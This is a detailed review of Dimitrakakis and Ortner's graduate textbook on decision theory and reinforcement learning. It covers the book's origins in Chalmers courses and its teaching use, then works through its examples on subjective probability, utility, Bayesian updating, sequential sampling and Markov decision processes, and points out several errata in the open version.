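# "Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Reinforcement Learning" by Christos Dimitrakakis and Ronald Ortner

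## The book, its readers and its use in teaching

*Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Reinforcement Learning* is a graduate textbook by Christos Dimitrakakis and Ronald Ortner on how to choose well when the facts are uncertain, and how a machine can learn to do so by trial and error. Springer published it in December 2022, with the subtitle "Theory and Algorithms", as volume 223 of the Intelligent Systems Reference Library. It has 11 chapters and 243 pages. The authors wrote it for graduate students interested in statistical decision making and the foundations of reinforcement learning.

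Dimitrakakis works in the chair of data science at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland and also lists Oslo and Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, on a personal page. Ortner belongs to the chair of information technology at Montanuniversität Leoben in Austria.

The University of Neuchâtel's repository has a free version of the text, dated 28 April 2023. The printed book came out about five months earlier, and the two may differ in places. In the preface to the free version, Dimitrakakis and Ortner (2023) mention a technical appendix on probability, but the only appendix there is a list of symbols, so readers who need a refresher will have to find one elsewhere.

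### Learning by acting

Reinforcement learning is the problem of learning how to behave in an unknown environment by acting in it. The learner, or agent, takes an action that affects the environment, then gets an observation (whatever it can sense of the result) and usually a reward, a number for how good the result was. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to learn from the observations and rewards how to collect as much total reward as possible. Dimitrakakis and Ortner think the problem is fundamental to artificial intelligence because engineers can often state what they want a robot or a car to achieve without knowing the best way to achieve it.

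Their first example is a choice of restaurant on holiday. The best place a traveller has found so far is Les Epinards, where the food is usually good. A recommendations website praises King's Arm, which the traveller has never tried and which could be much better or much worse. The right choice depends on how much the traveller knows about each place and on how many days of the holiday remain. On the last day a discovery has no further use, so the authors favour Les Epinards unless the traveller expects King's Arm to be significantly better. (Strictly, "significantly" is too strong. With one meal left, any advantage in expected utility is enough, and a dislike of risky dinners is already part of the utility.)

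With a week left, the traveller has more reason to try King's Arm. If it is better, they can eat there for the rest of the stay, and if it is worse, they lose only one good meal. This argument assumes that the traveller can always go back to Les Epinards and that one dinner is a fair guide to the next. If King's Arm has good and bad nights, a single visit can mislead, and finding out whether it is better takes more than one meal.

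The exploration-exploitation trade-off is the choice between an option known to be good and one that would teach the agent something. It arises only when the agent's actions determine which data it receives. A commuter who always takes the same route learns how long it takes on different days but nothing about other routes. An analyst working with a finished data set does not face this trade-off if the decision will not affect future data.

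The book devotes most of its first half to what it means to hold a belief, want something and choose accordingly, before turning to reinforcement learning.

| Chapter | Heading | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Meanings of probability; the restaurant |
| 2 | Subjective probability and utility | Numbers for beliefs and for wants |
| 3 | Decision problems | Choosing once, with or without data |
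| 4 | Estimation | Learning unknown quantities from data |
| 5 | Sequential sampling | When to stop collecting data |
| 6 | Experiment design and MDPs | Bandit problems; planning in a known environment |
| 7 | Simulation-based algorithms | Learning from sampled experience |
| 8 | Approximate representations | Problems too large to solve exactly |
| 9 | Bayesian reinforcement learning | Learning with a prior over environments |
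| 10 | Distribution-free reinforcement learning | Guarantees that need no prior |
| 11 | Conclusion | Topics left out |

(The preface to the open version places sequential problems in chapters 3 and 4. That is a slip: they start in chapter 5.)

### From course notes to textbook

Dimitrakakis (2013) had already used the restaurant example to introduce a course at Chalmers, in *Decision making under uncertainty*, a set of slides dated 29 October 2013. That version is set on a Friday rather than on a holiday, and the options are to go to Les Epinards, to call King's Arm and reserve, or to look at the King's Arm menu and then decide. The book drops the menu and adds the number of days left in the holiday. Adding the days left is a clear improvement, since the answer depends heavily on them. Dropping the menu is a small loss, because reading it is an easy way to learn something before committing,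 and chapter 5 is largely about when such information is worth getting.

Dimitrakakis had a practical reason to write notes. The course at Chalmers drew on up to four books, each with its own notation, which is a lot to ask of a student in one term. According to an undated course description from Chalmers, the course followed no particular book. The first part drew mainly on Morris DeGroot's *Optimal Statistical Decisions*. The second started with Martin Puterman's book on Markov decision processes, moved on to parts of Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis's *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, and covered some of Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning and Games* if time allowed.

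*Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a 12-chapter text posted on the class forum Piazza and dated 28 April 2014, is almost certainly an early draft of the book, although its title page names no author. Its opening sentence is nearly the same as the one in the 2023 preface, the two restaurants have the same names, and its marking scheme matches the one on Dimitrakakis's slides. The draft also has a chapter on basic probability and one on hypothesis testing, which includes a section called "The fallacy of P-values". The open version has no chapter on either topic.

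Springer's description of the book retains traces of the old Chalmers course. It says that Dimitrakakis and Ortner offer recent research on "learning with expert advice", in wording close to that of the course description. Springer also promises a thorough understanding of the meaning of hypothesis testing. No chapter or section heading in the open version mentions either subject, and Dimitrakakis and Ortner write in the conclusion that they ignored adversarial settings, which are central to Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's book. Readers interested specifically in learning with expert advice would probably be better served by that book.

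Students contributed to the text. In 2013 Dimitrakakis gave 10% of the course grade for participation, which included corrections to the course notes. Exercises made up 40% and a project the other 50%. For the project, each team programmed an environment and an agent, and every agent then had to act in every team's environment. In the preface Dimitrakakis and Ortner thank the students of two courses, "Decision making under uncertainty" and "Advanced topics in reinforcement learning and decision making", for bearing with early drafts.

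Chalmers ran the advanced course in spring 2018. Chalmers' *Courses in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* announced that the introductory course, now with "reinforcement learning" in its title, would run again in February and March 2020 if enough people registered. Dimitrakakis was to teach it with Debabrota Basu, a postdoctoral researcher at Chalmers. The announcement links to a "course book", probably the draft, without giving its title.

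### Had nobody done it before?

Springer also claims in its description that the core elements of decision theory, Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning had not previously appeared together in a concise volume. Taken literally, this is hard to defend, because Mykel Kochenderfer's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2015) already combined probabilistic models and utility theory with planning and reinforcement learning. It also included applications ranging from speech recognition to aircraft collision avoidance.

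*Algorithms for Decision Making*, which Kochenderfer wrote with Tim Wheeler and Kyle Wray, also covers similar topics. It starts with how to represent and update beliefs, moves on to simple decisions, and then covers sequential problems, with exact solutions before approximate ones. Dimitrakakis and Ortner follow almost the same order. The MaRDI portal, a mathematical research database, recommends their book to people who look up the Kochenderfer book.

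Unlike *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard introduction to the field, starts from the learning problem without first deriving a theory of rational choice from beliefs and preferences, and it has few proofs. Leif Döring, who teaches the mathematics of the subject in the University of Mannheim's *Reinforcement Learning* course, tells students that Sutton and Barto cover all the major ideas but skip essentially all the details.

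The claim holds up only where it concerns proofs. Dimitrakakis and Ortner set out to give elementary proofs of the most important theorems, and in under 250 pages they go from axioms about belief to a proof that bounds a learning algorithm's regret in an unknown environment. Neither Kochenderfer's books nor Sutton and Barto's set out to do that. For more depth on regret bounds, Dimitrakakis and Ortner refer readers to *Bandit Algorithms* (2020), a longer book by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári.

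No published review of the book turned up.

### Who teaches from it

Dimitrakakis now teaches a course at the University of Neuchâtel called *Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, the book's title with its two halves swapped. In 2026–27 it runs in spring, is worth 5 credits and has two weekly periods of lectures and two of exercises. It is part of the master's degrees in applied economics, finance and computer science. Students need linear algebra, calculus, probability theory and basic programming skills. Mandatory assignments count for 20% of the grade, a group project for 40% and a written exam for 40%, and students must pass all three. The year before, the assignments carried no marks and the project counted for 60%.

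Most of the syllabus covers the same topics as the book. Students start with statistical decision problems and Bayesian inference, move on to Markov decision processes and backwards induction, and then study learning algorithms such as Q-learning, followed by Bayesian reinforcement learning and upper confidence bounds (chapter 10). The last two topics have no chapter of their own in the book. These are inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner watches somebody act and tries to infer that person's rewards, and multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several learners share an environment. Dimitrakakis and Ortner acknowledge in their conclusion that they give no algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning and do not examine Markov games, the usual model for several agents who act over time. The syllabus also omits sequential sampling, which has its own chapter in the book.

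All this makes it likely that the Neuchâtel students read the book, but the university names no textbook for the course. The firm evidence of classroom use comes from the preface, which refers to drafts of the book. Dimitrakakis's other courses share only their subject with the book. In a Neuchâtel seminar in 2024–25, students presented and reviewed recent papers, and the previous year's seminar was only for people writing a thesis on reinforcement learning. For a course in Oslo, Dimitrakakis wrote a separate set of notes, *Machine learning in science and society* (2019), which has chapters on privacy, fairness and causality before bandit problems.

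I also found no course by an outside teacher that uses the book. Döring refers Mannheim students to Sutton and Barto for further reading, and McGill's 2026 course follows their textbook almost section by section, from bandit problems to dynamic programming. That is an understandable choice for a first course, since Dimitrakakis and Ortner require more mathematics, and require it earlier.

### An exercise: X-ray or ECG?

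An exercise at the end of chapter 3 gives a good idea of the work. A patient comes to an emergency room with chest pain. Half of such patients have acute coronary syndrome (ACS), a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. An untreated ACS patient dies within days with probability 2%, a treated one with probability 0.2%. Treating somebody who does not have ACS kills with probability 0.1%. (The authors adapted these figures loosely from several studies and warn that they are not really accurate.)

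In one exercise, a doctor learns whether a patient smokes and then orders either an X-ray, which can reveal lung cancer, or an ECG, which can reveal ACS. After the test, the doctor decides whether to treat the heart. Students have to draw a diagram of the problem, work out a posterior for when the doctor orders the X-ray, and find the best decision rule.

Smoking comes first. Two thirds of ACS patients smoke, against a quarter of the others, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that a smoker has ACS is

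$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14}=\frac{8}{11}\approx 73\%.$$

For a non-smoker the same calculation gives 4/13, about 31%. An X-ray cannot change these probabilities, because the exercise treats cancer and ACS as independent once the doctor knows whether the patient smokes. An ECG can change them, because it is positive for two thirds of patients with ACS and a quarter of those without. If it is equally accurate for smokers and non-smokers, a positive result raises the probability of ACS to 88% for a smoker and 54% for a non-smoker, and a negative result lowers it to 54% and 16% respectively.

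The treatment decision depends on $p$, the probability of ACS after the test. A treated patient dies with probability $0.002p + 0.001(1-p)$. An untreated patient dies with probability $0.02p$, assuming that patients without ACS are in no danger if untreated (the book gives no figure for that case). Treatment is better when $0.018p > 0.001(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above 1/19, about 5%.

But $p$ never gets near 5%. Its lowest value, across all smoking histories and test results, is 16%, so the best rule is to treat everybody, and it makes no difference which test the doctor orders. A student who has just worked through all the posteriors may find this annoying, and it is not clear that the authors intended it. Still, it is useful to discover by hand that the ECG is informative about the heart but worth nothing here, because no result would change what the doctor does. Leaving a non-smoker with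 a negative ECG untreated would be the better choice only if the treatment killed at least about 0.36% of patients without ACS, more than three times the rate in the exercise.

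## Belief, utility and the best decision

The emergency-room exercise gives students every probability, and the only thing that matters is whether the patient lives. Outside a textbook, people have to supply both the probabilities and the values. Dimitrakakis and Ortner therefore begin, in chapter 2, with what would justify expressing a belief as a number.

### From "more likely" to a number

They start from comparisons. Someone may have no idea what number to put on rain tomorrow and still think rain more likely than snow. Following DeGroot, Dimitrakakis and Ortner make five assumptions about such judgements, labelled SP1 to SP5:

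- SP1: Of any two events, the person thinks one more likely than the other, or thinks them equally likely.
- SP2: Suppose two events each split into two parts that cannot both happen. If each part of A is no more likely than the matching part of B, then A is no more likely than B.
- SP3: Nothing is less likely than an impossible event, and a certain event is more likely than an impossible one.
- SP4: If every event in an endlessly shrinking sequence is at least as likely as B, so is whatever they all have in common.
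- SP5: The person can also compare events with a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which is more likely to land in a longer interval than in a shorter one.

Without SP5, my judgements about which events are more likely may not determine exact probabilities. If I think rain is more likely than no rain, my probability of rain is above 1/2, but 0.51 and 0.99 both fit that judgement. With SP5, I can compare rain with the random number landing below 0.6. If rain is more likely than that, but less likely than the number landing below 0.7, my probability of rain is between 0.6 and 0.7. Further comparisons narrow the range to a single value, where rain is exactly as likely as the number landing below it. "Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Reinforcement Learning" defines this value as the probability of rain. The value is unique because a longer interval is strictly more likely to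 contain the random number, so landing below 0.66 is more likely than landing below 0.65.

SP5 also guarantees that there is a probability that fits the judgements. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* presents an example, published by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg in 1959, of judgements that no probability fits. The example has five possible outcomes, *a* to *e*. Somebody thinks *d* more likely than "*a* or *c*", "*b* or *c*" more likely than "*a* or *d*", and "*a* or *e*" more likely than "*c* or *d*". Adding the three inequalities shows that any probability that fits them must make "*b* or *e*" more likely than "*a*, *c* or *d*". Yet the person can rank those two events the other way round without breaking any of Bruno de Finetti's axioms, which closely resemble SP1 to SP3.

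(SP2 is incomplete in the open version. It should add that if one part of A is strictly less likely than its match, A is strictly less likely than B. Without this, the authors' theorem that SP1 to SP3 make judgements transitive is false. Take a race that one of three horses must win. A punter could think Ash less likely to win than Birch, Birch less likely than Cedar and Cedar less likely than Ash, while thinking every pair of horses as likely to include the winner as all three, and more likely than any single horse. That satisfies SP1 to SP3 as printed. With the missing half restored, the theorem holds.)

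### Is ignorance allowed?

I would question assumption SP1 first. Dimitrakakis and Ortner accept that under it "we are not allowed to claim ignorance", but they do not argue that a reasonable person has to obey it. Konek, for example, has no opinion on whether copper rising above £2 a pound by 2025 is more likely than nickel rising above £3, and he does not think the two are equally likely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes how indifference and indecision can lead to different behaviour, even though anyone offered a bet on copper or a bet on nickel has to pick one. Someone who is indifferent between the two bets will choose copper if a pound is added to its prize, while someone who is undecided may remain so even with the extra pound.

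In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies that blue is more likely than red. One solution is to describe the person's belief by a set of distributions, with the probability of red at 1/3 and that of blue anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

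A set of probabilities describes more accurately what the person knows, but Katie Steele argues in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* that it can make Ellsberg's choices permissible without explaining why anyone would settle on them. Explaining that requires a further rule. For example, a person who judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning gets 1/3 for red against 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" against 1/3 for "not blue", and so makes the usual choices. SP1 is therefore best seen as a simplification that avoids the need for such a rule.

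An exercise in chapter 2 resembles Ellsberg's case. Half the balls in one urn are red, and the other urn has an unknown share of red balls that averages one half. Under the book's theory, the urns are equally good for a single draw. For several draws from the same urn, a player whose utility rises ever more slowly with winnings should choose the known urn, because the unknown one makes very good and very bad totals more likely. Caution about unknown odds can therefore be compatible with SP1 over several draws, but not in Ellsberg's single draw.

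### Utility, and a hypothesis about gambles

Utility is a number that expresses how much a decision maker wants an outcome. For it to exist, preferences must not run in circles, and sensible-looking rules can break this condition. Suppose an employer prefers the candidate with better grades if the gap is at least one point, and otherwise the one with more experience. Ana has ten years' experience and a grade of 7.0, Ben six years and 7.6, Cleo two years and 8.2. The employer prefers Ana to Ben, Ben to Cleo, and Cleo to Ana. (The authors use the same rule, but a sign error in the open version puts their first candidate ahead on both counts, so no cycle arises.)

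Ranking outcomes is not enough for choosing between gambles. In one of the book's examples, one route takes either 10 or 30 minutes, with equal probability. Another takes 15 minutes with probability 80% and 35 minutes with probability 20%. The first route has a better best case and a better worst case, but it takes 20 minutes on average, while the second takes 19. Someone who only wants to minimize average travel time should take the second.

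Dimitrakakis and Ortner assume the expected utility hypothesis, under which people prefer one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, is higher. They do not derive it, which is a little surprising given the care they take over probability.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. The preferences must be complete and transitive. They must also be continuous, so that if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q. The fourth axiom is independence, which means that if P is better than Q, then a 30% chance of P is better than a 30% chance of Q when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. Leonard Savage also derived the probabilities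 from choices. Suppes illustrates this approach in *The Measurement of Belief* with a distributor deciding how many loaves to buy when it might rain. The advantage of using axioms is that people who doubt the conclusion can identify which axiom they reject.

The book includes a way to test the hypothesis. An experimenter asks someone what sure amount is as good as an even chance of 0 or 100, and the person answers 25. The experimenter then asks the same about 0 or 25 and about 25 or 100, and the person answers 6.25 and 56.25. Finally, the experimenter asks about an even chance of 6.25 or 56.25. If the hypothesis holds, the answer should be 25 again, as it would be for someone with a square-root utility, which also produces the earlier answers. Any other final answer violates the hypothesis, whatever the person's utility function.

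### Two choices that must match

Dimitrakakis and Ortner also give readers two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, whom they don't name. The first is between a certain 500,000 and a gamble with a 10% chance of 2,500,000, an 89% chance of 500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 500,000 and a 10% chance of 2,500,000. Many people take the certain 500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of 2,500,000 in the second.

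No utility function allows this. Writing amounts in thousands, taking the certain money means that

$$U(500) > 0.10\,U(2500) + 0.89\,U(500) + 0.01\,U(0).$$

Subtract $0.89\,U(500)$ from both sides and add $0.89\,U(0)$:

$$0.11\,U(500) + 0.89\,U(0) > 0.10\,U(2500) + 0.90\,U(0).$$

This means that the 11% chance of 500,000 is better than the 10% chance of 2,500,000. The algebra only replaces one 89% chance shared by both gambles with another, which independence permits.

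Dimitrakakis and Ortner offer two explanations for people who choose otherwise: either they do not follow the hypothesis, or they have not really taken in the stated probabilities. A third possibility is that ending up with nothing after turning down a certain 500,000 may feel much worse than losing a long shot. The two zeros would then be different outcomes, and the algebra would no longer apply. This makes the choices consistent with the hypothesis, but almost any choices can be made consistent with it if we may redescribe outcomes freely. I think the example is stronger evidence against the hypothesis as a description of how people choose than as advice on how they should.

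The St. Petersburg game is a problem for a narrower idea, that utility is proportional to money. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives $2^n$ units if that takes $n$ tosses. Each possible $n$ adds $2^n \cdot 2^{-n} = 1$ to the average payout, which is therefore infinite, yet hardly anybody would pay a fortune to play. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a player with capital $C$ should pay at most the $k$ for which

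$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-n}\ln(C-k+2^n)=\ln C.$$

*Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Reinforcement Learning* gives the limit as 14 units for a capital of 10,000, 6 for 100 and 4 for 10. The 14 and the 4 are right if rounded down, but the 6 in the open version is wrong, because the formula gives about 7.8.

A logarithmic utility function does not solve the problem for every game of this kind. If the prize were $e^{2^n}$, the expected logarithm would again be infinite. Only a utility function with an upper limit rules out all such games. The book also gives a simpler explanation, which is that no bank can pay without limit. If the bank has only 1,024 units, the average payout falls to 10 or 11, depending on whether a player whose prize would exceed that amount gets nothing or all 1,024 units.

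### Three ways to choose

Chapter 3 combines belief and utility. The Bayes decision is the choice with the highest expected utility under the decision maker's current belief. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Regret is the utility lost compared with the best choice in hindsight, and a cautious person may want to keep the largest possible regret small. The chapter compares the three using the example of an open-air concert with a 50% chance of rain.

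| | Utility if it rains | Utility if dry | Expected utility | Worst utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | −1 | 10 | 4.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 9 |

(The open version prints −0.5 as the expected utility of staying at home, but its own figures give 0.5.)

Going is the Bayes decision and also minimises the largest regret, while maximin favours staying at home. Going remains the Bayes decision until the chance of rain reaches 90%. The other two rules don't use the forecast, so maximin would favour staying at home even if the chance of rain were 1%, and minimising the largest regret would favour going even if it were 99%. Ignoring the forecast makes sense if the forecast is worthless or an opponent controls the weather, but otherwise wastes useful information.

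Minimising the largest regret is also awkward because the choice can depend on an option that nobody following the rule would take. Suppose there is also a bet on rain, with utility 12 if it rains and −20 if it stays dry, and that whoever takes it cannot go to the concert. The bet raises the best possible result in the rain to 12, so the largest regret becomes 13 for going, 12 for staying at home and 30 for the bet. Adding the bet therefore changes the choice from going to staying at home.

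*Expected* regret ranks the options the same way as expected utility, because both options are compared with the same hindsight average. Here a person who always knew the weather in advance would get 5 on average, so going has an expected regret of 0.5, which is also the most a perfect forecast could be worth. A convexity theorem in Chapter 3 implies more generally that free information cannot lower the expected utility of someone who makes Bayes decisions.

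### Deciding after the data arrive

Information changes belief through Bayes' theorem. The prior is the belief held before seeing some data, and the posterior is the belief after updating on it:

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(B\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

In the book's example, a weather station had forecast no rain on half of the rainy days and 90% of the dry days. Someone who gives rain a 40% chance and then hears a forecast of no rain should lower that chance to $0.2/(0.2+0.54)$, or about 27%.

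A decision maker who expects data could choose in advance a policy that assigns an action to each possible observation. But there are often far too many policies to compare. If three experts each either recommend a restaurant or don't, there are eight possible sets of opinions and so $2^8=256$ policies for going or not going. A decision maker who waits for the opinions has only two options to compare.

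Waiting loses nothing, because the expected utility of a policy $\pi$ splits into one piece for each observation $x$:

$$U(\xi,\pi)=\sum_x P_\xi(x)\sum_\omega \xi(\omega\mid x)\,U(\omega,\pi(x)).$$

Here $\xi$ is the prior over the unknown facts $\omega$, $P_\xi(x)$ is the probability of seeing $x$, and $\xi(\omega\mid x)$ is the posterior. The choice of $\pi(x)$ affects only the term for $x$, so maximizing each term separately maximizes the whole sum. The action that maximizes each term is the Bayes decision under that posterior. This argument requires that the decision maker be free to choose a different action for every observation. Someone restricted to simple rules, such as a straight line separating two classes, has to compare whole policies.

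Fairness imposes a restriction of this kind. In a short passage on classification, Dimitrakakis and Ortner point out that a college or a mortgage lender affects a whole population, so more than its own utility matters. They mention two notions of fairness. One requires decisions to be independent of a sensitive trait such as ethnicity, perhaps after allowing for other facts. The other is meritocratic and requires that better candidates get better outcomes and similar people get similar treatment. They add that some of these requirements cannot all be fully satisfied at once, and refer readers elsewhere for the details. They do not mention that the independence requirement conflicts with their own shortcut of deciding each application separately, using its posterior. Independence is a property of the whole policy, so a lender who has to respect it can no longer use that shortcut.

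### Pricing insurance with two models

The insurance exercise in chapter 3 shows how much a posterior can depend on the candidate models. An insurer covers a loss of 150 that happens with probability 1 in 1,000, so each policy costs it 0.15 on average. It must choose a single premium from 15, 20, ..., 60 for customers whose incomes take the same values. It does not know whether these incomes follow a model of the general population or a model of high-tech employees. The prior gives the high-tech model 75% because the customers seem likely to work in that sector.

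With the utility function in the exercise, a customer buys whenever the premium is no higher than their income. The function penalizes large losses so heavily that customers would pay their entire income to avoid a 1-in-1,000 risk, which makes the exercise better as practice with Bayes' theorem than as a description of insurance. The best premium is 30 if the general model is right and 35 if the high-tech model is right. Under the prior, it is 35, with an expected profit of 26.4 per interested customer.

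The insurer then surveys 1,000 people, and 126 are interested. Multiplying the probabilities of their 126 incomes shows that the answers are 5.34 times as likely under the general model, so the high-tech model falls to

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75+0.25\times 5.34}\approx 36\%.$$

Seven people with an income of 25 account for almost all of this. The general model gives that income a probability of 12% and the high-tech model only 1%, so these seven incomes favour the general model by $12^7$ to 1, or about 36 million to 1. The incomes of the other 119 people favour the high-tech model by nearly 7 million to 1. If the high-tech model gave 2% instead of 1% to an income of 25, and 7% instead of 8% to an income of 15, its posterior probability would be about 97%.

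Neither model fits those seven people well. Among 126 customers, the high-tech model predicts about one with an income of 25 and the general model about fifteen. Bayes' theorem can only divide belief between the models on offer, so the 36% doesn't show that both may be wrong. Luckily for the insurer, this hardly matters here. A premium of 35 is still best after the survey, and would be as long as the high-tech model had a probability above 28%, although the expected profit falls to 23.5.

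In the last part of the exercise, students have to come up with something better than two models. A good answer, given in Chapter 4, is to put a prior on all possible income distributions.

### Priors that are easy to update

Conjugate priors make the posterior easy to compute. A prior is conjugate to a type of data if the posterior always belongs to the same family as the prior, so that updating only changes a few parameters. A simple example is a coin with an unknown probability $\omega$ of heads. A Beta prior with parameters $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_0$ has a density proportional to $\omega^{\alpha_1-1}(1-\omega)^{\alpha_0-1}$. The probability of a particular sequence with $s$ heads and $f$ tails is $\omega^s(1-\omega)^f$. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution, with parameters $\alpha_1+s$ and $\alpha_0+f$.

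The parameters therefore work like tosses the person has already seen. In the book's example, they start at 100 and 100, a strong belief that the coin is nearly fair, but the true probability of heads is 0.6. If 60% of the tosses land heads, the average of the belief moves from 0.5 to 0.505 after 10 tosses, 0.533 after 100 and 0.583 after 1,000.

The Dirichlet distribution does the same for more than two outcomes. If the insurer starts with a count of one for each of the ten incomes and adds the survey counts, its estimated probability of an income of 25 is 8/136, or 5.9%, about halfway between the two models' estimates. The best premium is again 35, with an expected profit of 25.6.

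A posterior also yields credible intervals. A 50% credible interval is a range that, according to the person's belief, contains the unknown quantity with probability 50%. Dimitrakakis and Ortner tested how often such intervals miss by simulating 1,000 trials of 100 coin tosses, starting each trial from a Beta(10, 10) prior. When they drew each coin's true probability from that prior, the intervals missed about half the time throughout, as expected.

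They then set the true probability to 0.6 in every trial. Now the intervals missed much more often at first, and the failure rate came down to about 50% only as the data outweighed the prior. (My own calculation gives 62% after ten tosses, for intervals that leave out equal probability on each side. The open version says that these intervals stay centred on the initial guess, but they must move towards 0.6, or the failure rate could not fall.)

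A 50% interval is right half the time on average over the cases that the prior describes, but not necessarily for any particular coin. With little data and a poor prior, the interval can be badly overconfident. Later in chapter 4, the authors address this with bounds that need no prior, including Hoeffding's inequality, which they use again in chapter 10.

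## Decisions over time in a known environment

The insurer in chapter 3 had its survey answers before setting a premium. In chapter 5, Dimitrakakis and Ortner let the decision maker choose how much data to collect, with a cost for each observation.

Dimitrakakis and Ortner's first example is an inspector who wants to know whether fewer than 10 of 100 items are faulty. The inspector can stop after finding either 10 faulty items or 91 good ones. They say this costs considerably less than testing all 100, but that is true only of bad batches, since a batch with no faults still takes 91 tests.

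### When to stop looking

The savings are larger in the next example. One of two hypotheses is true, and the decision maker thinks them equally likely. Each observation costs 0.01 and has a 10% chance of revealing which hypothesis is true. Otherwise it reveals nothing. Choosing the wrong hypothesis at the end costs 10.

Suppose the decision maker has to fix the number of observations, $n$, in advance. The chance that all of them are uninformative is $0.9^n$, and a guess then loses 5 on average. The expected utility is therefore

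$$V(n) = -5\cdot 0.9^n - 0.01n.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $n \approx 37.6$, and the best whole number is 38. The observations cost 0.38 and the remaining risk of a wrong guess costs 0.09, so the value is about −0.47. (The open version has a sign error in its formula for this value. The formula would give +0.28, although nobody can do better than 0 here.)

Most of that 0.38 is wasted because an informative observation usually arrives much earlier. A decision maker who stops at the first informative observation, but never goes beyond 38, makes $(1-0.9^{38})/(1-0.9) \approx 9.8$ observations on average. The expected observation cost is then 0.10, the expected loss from a wrong guess is still 0.09, and the value rises to about −0.19. Without the cap, the decision maker never has to guess and makes 10 observations on average, so the value is exactly −0.10.

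The cap is a mistake about sunk costs. Someone who reaches it still thinks the hypotheses equally likely and has already paid 0.38, which is lost whether they stop or continue. On average, guessing now would lose another 5, while continuing would cost only another 0.10. Continuing could cost more than an immediate guess, but only after more than 500 uninformative observations in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in $10^{23}$.

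Past results can affect whether another observation is worthwhile, even though past costs do not. The example assumes the decision maker knows the 10% rate. If there is also a 1% chance that the instrument is broken and will never reveal anything, each blank result raises the probability that it is broken. After 38 blanks this probability is 36%, and observing is still worthwhile. After 81 blanks, another observation is no longer worth 0.01.

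### Working backwards

Evidence is rarely this clear-cut, so the authors need a method for less convenient cases. Backwards induction means solving a problem of several steps by starting at the last step and working back. Let $V_j(\xi)$ be the best expected utility for someone with belief $\xi$ who may make at most $j$ more observations. With none left, $V_0(\xi)$ is the value of the Bayes decision. Otherwise,

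$$V_{j+1}(\xi)=\max\{V_0(\xi),\ \mathbb{E}\,V_j(\xi')-c\},$$

where $\xi'$ is the posterior after the next observation and $c$ is its cost. In the example, $V_0$ is −5, $V_1$ is $0.9\times(-5)-0.01=-4.51$ and $V_2$ is −4.07. By $V_{38}$ the value has reached −0.19, and it approaches −0.10 as the limit on observations rises. Permission to make one more observation can never hurt, since the decision maker can decline it.

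With two hypotheses, the best rule is to keep observing while the belief stays within some middle range and stop once it leaves. Statisticians call this the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with the same prior and costs as before. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters.

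A person who stops at a lead of $k$ is wrong with probability $1/(1+1.5^k)$. Wald's theorem, which the book proves, gives the expected number of tosses. By this theorem, the correct side's expected final lead equals its average gain per toss, 0.2, times the expected number of tosses. The best $k$ is 11, which takes 54 tosses on average, gives the wrong answer 1.1% of the time and has an expected total loss of 0.65.

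### A machine that can break

A Markov decision process (MDP) can model actions that change the world, as well as those that only change what a person knows, such as tossing a coin to learn about it. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state and reward. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

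In the basic version, the agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away has 35% of the weight of an immediate one. A discounted problem is equivalent to an undiscounted one that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step.

The value function of a policy gives the expected total future reward from each state. For the best policy, it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

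$$v(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big\}.$$

The value of a state is thus the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of wherever that action leads.

Consider a machine that earns 1 when it runs but breaks half the time. If it idles, it earns 0.6 and keeps working. A broken machine earns nothing for one step and then works again. Value iteration applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation over and over, starting here from zero. With $\gamma=0.9$ it gives:

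| Steps left | Run first | Idle first | Value if working | Value if broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 2.54 | 2.47 | 2.54 | 1.87 |

With one step left, a breakdown does no harm, so the owner should run the machine. With two steps left, a breakdown would waste the last step, so idling is slightly better. With three or more, there is time to repair the machine and use it again, so running is best. As the horizon grows, the value of a working machine approaches $1/0.145 \approx 6.90$ and that of a broken one approaches 6.21.

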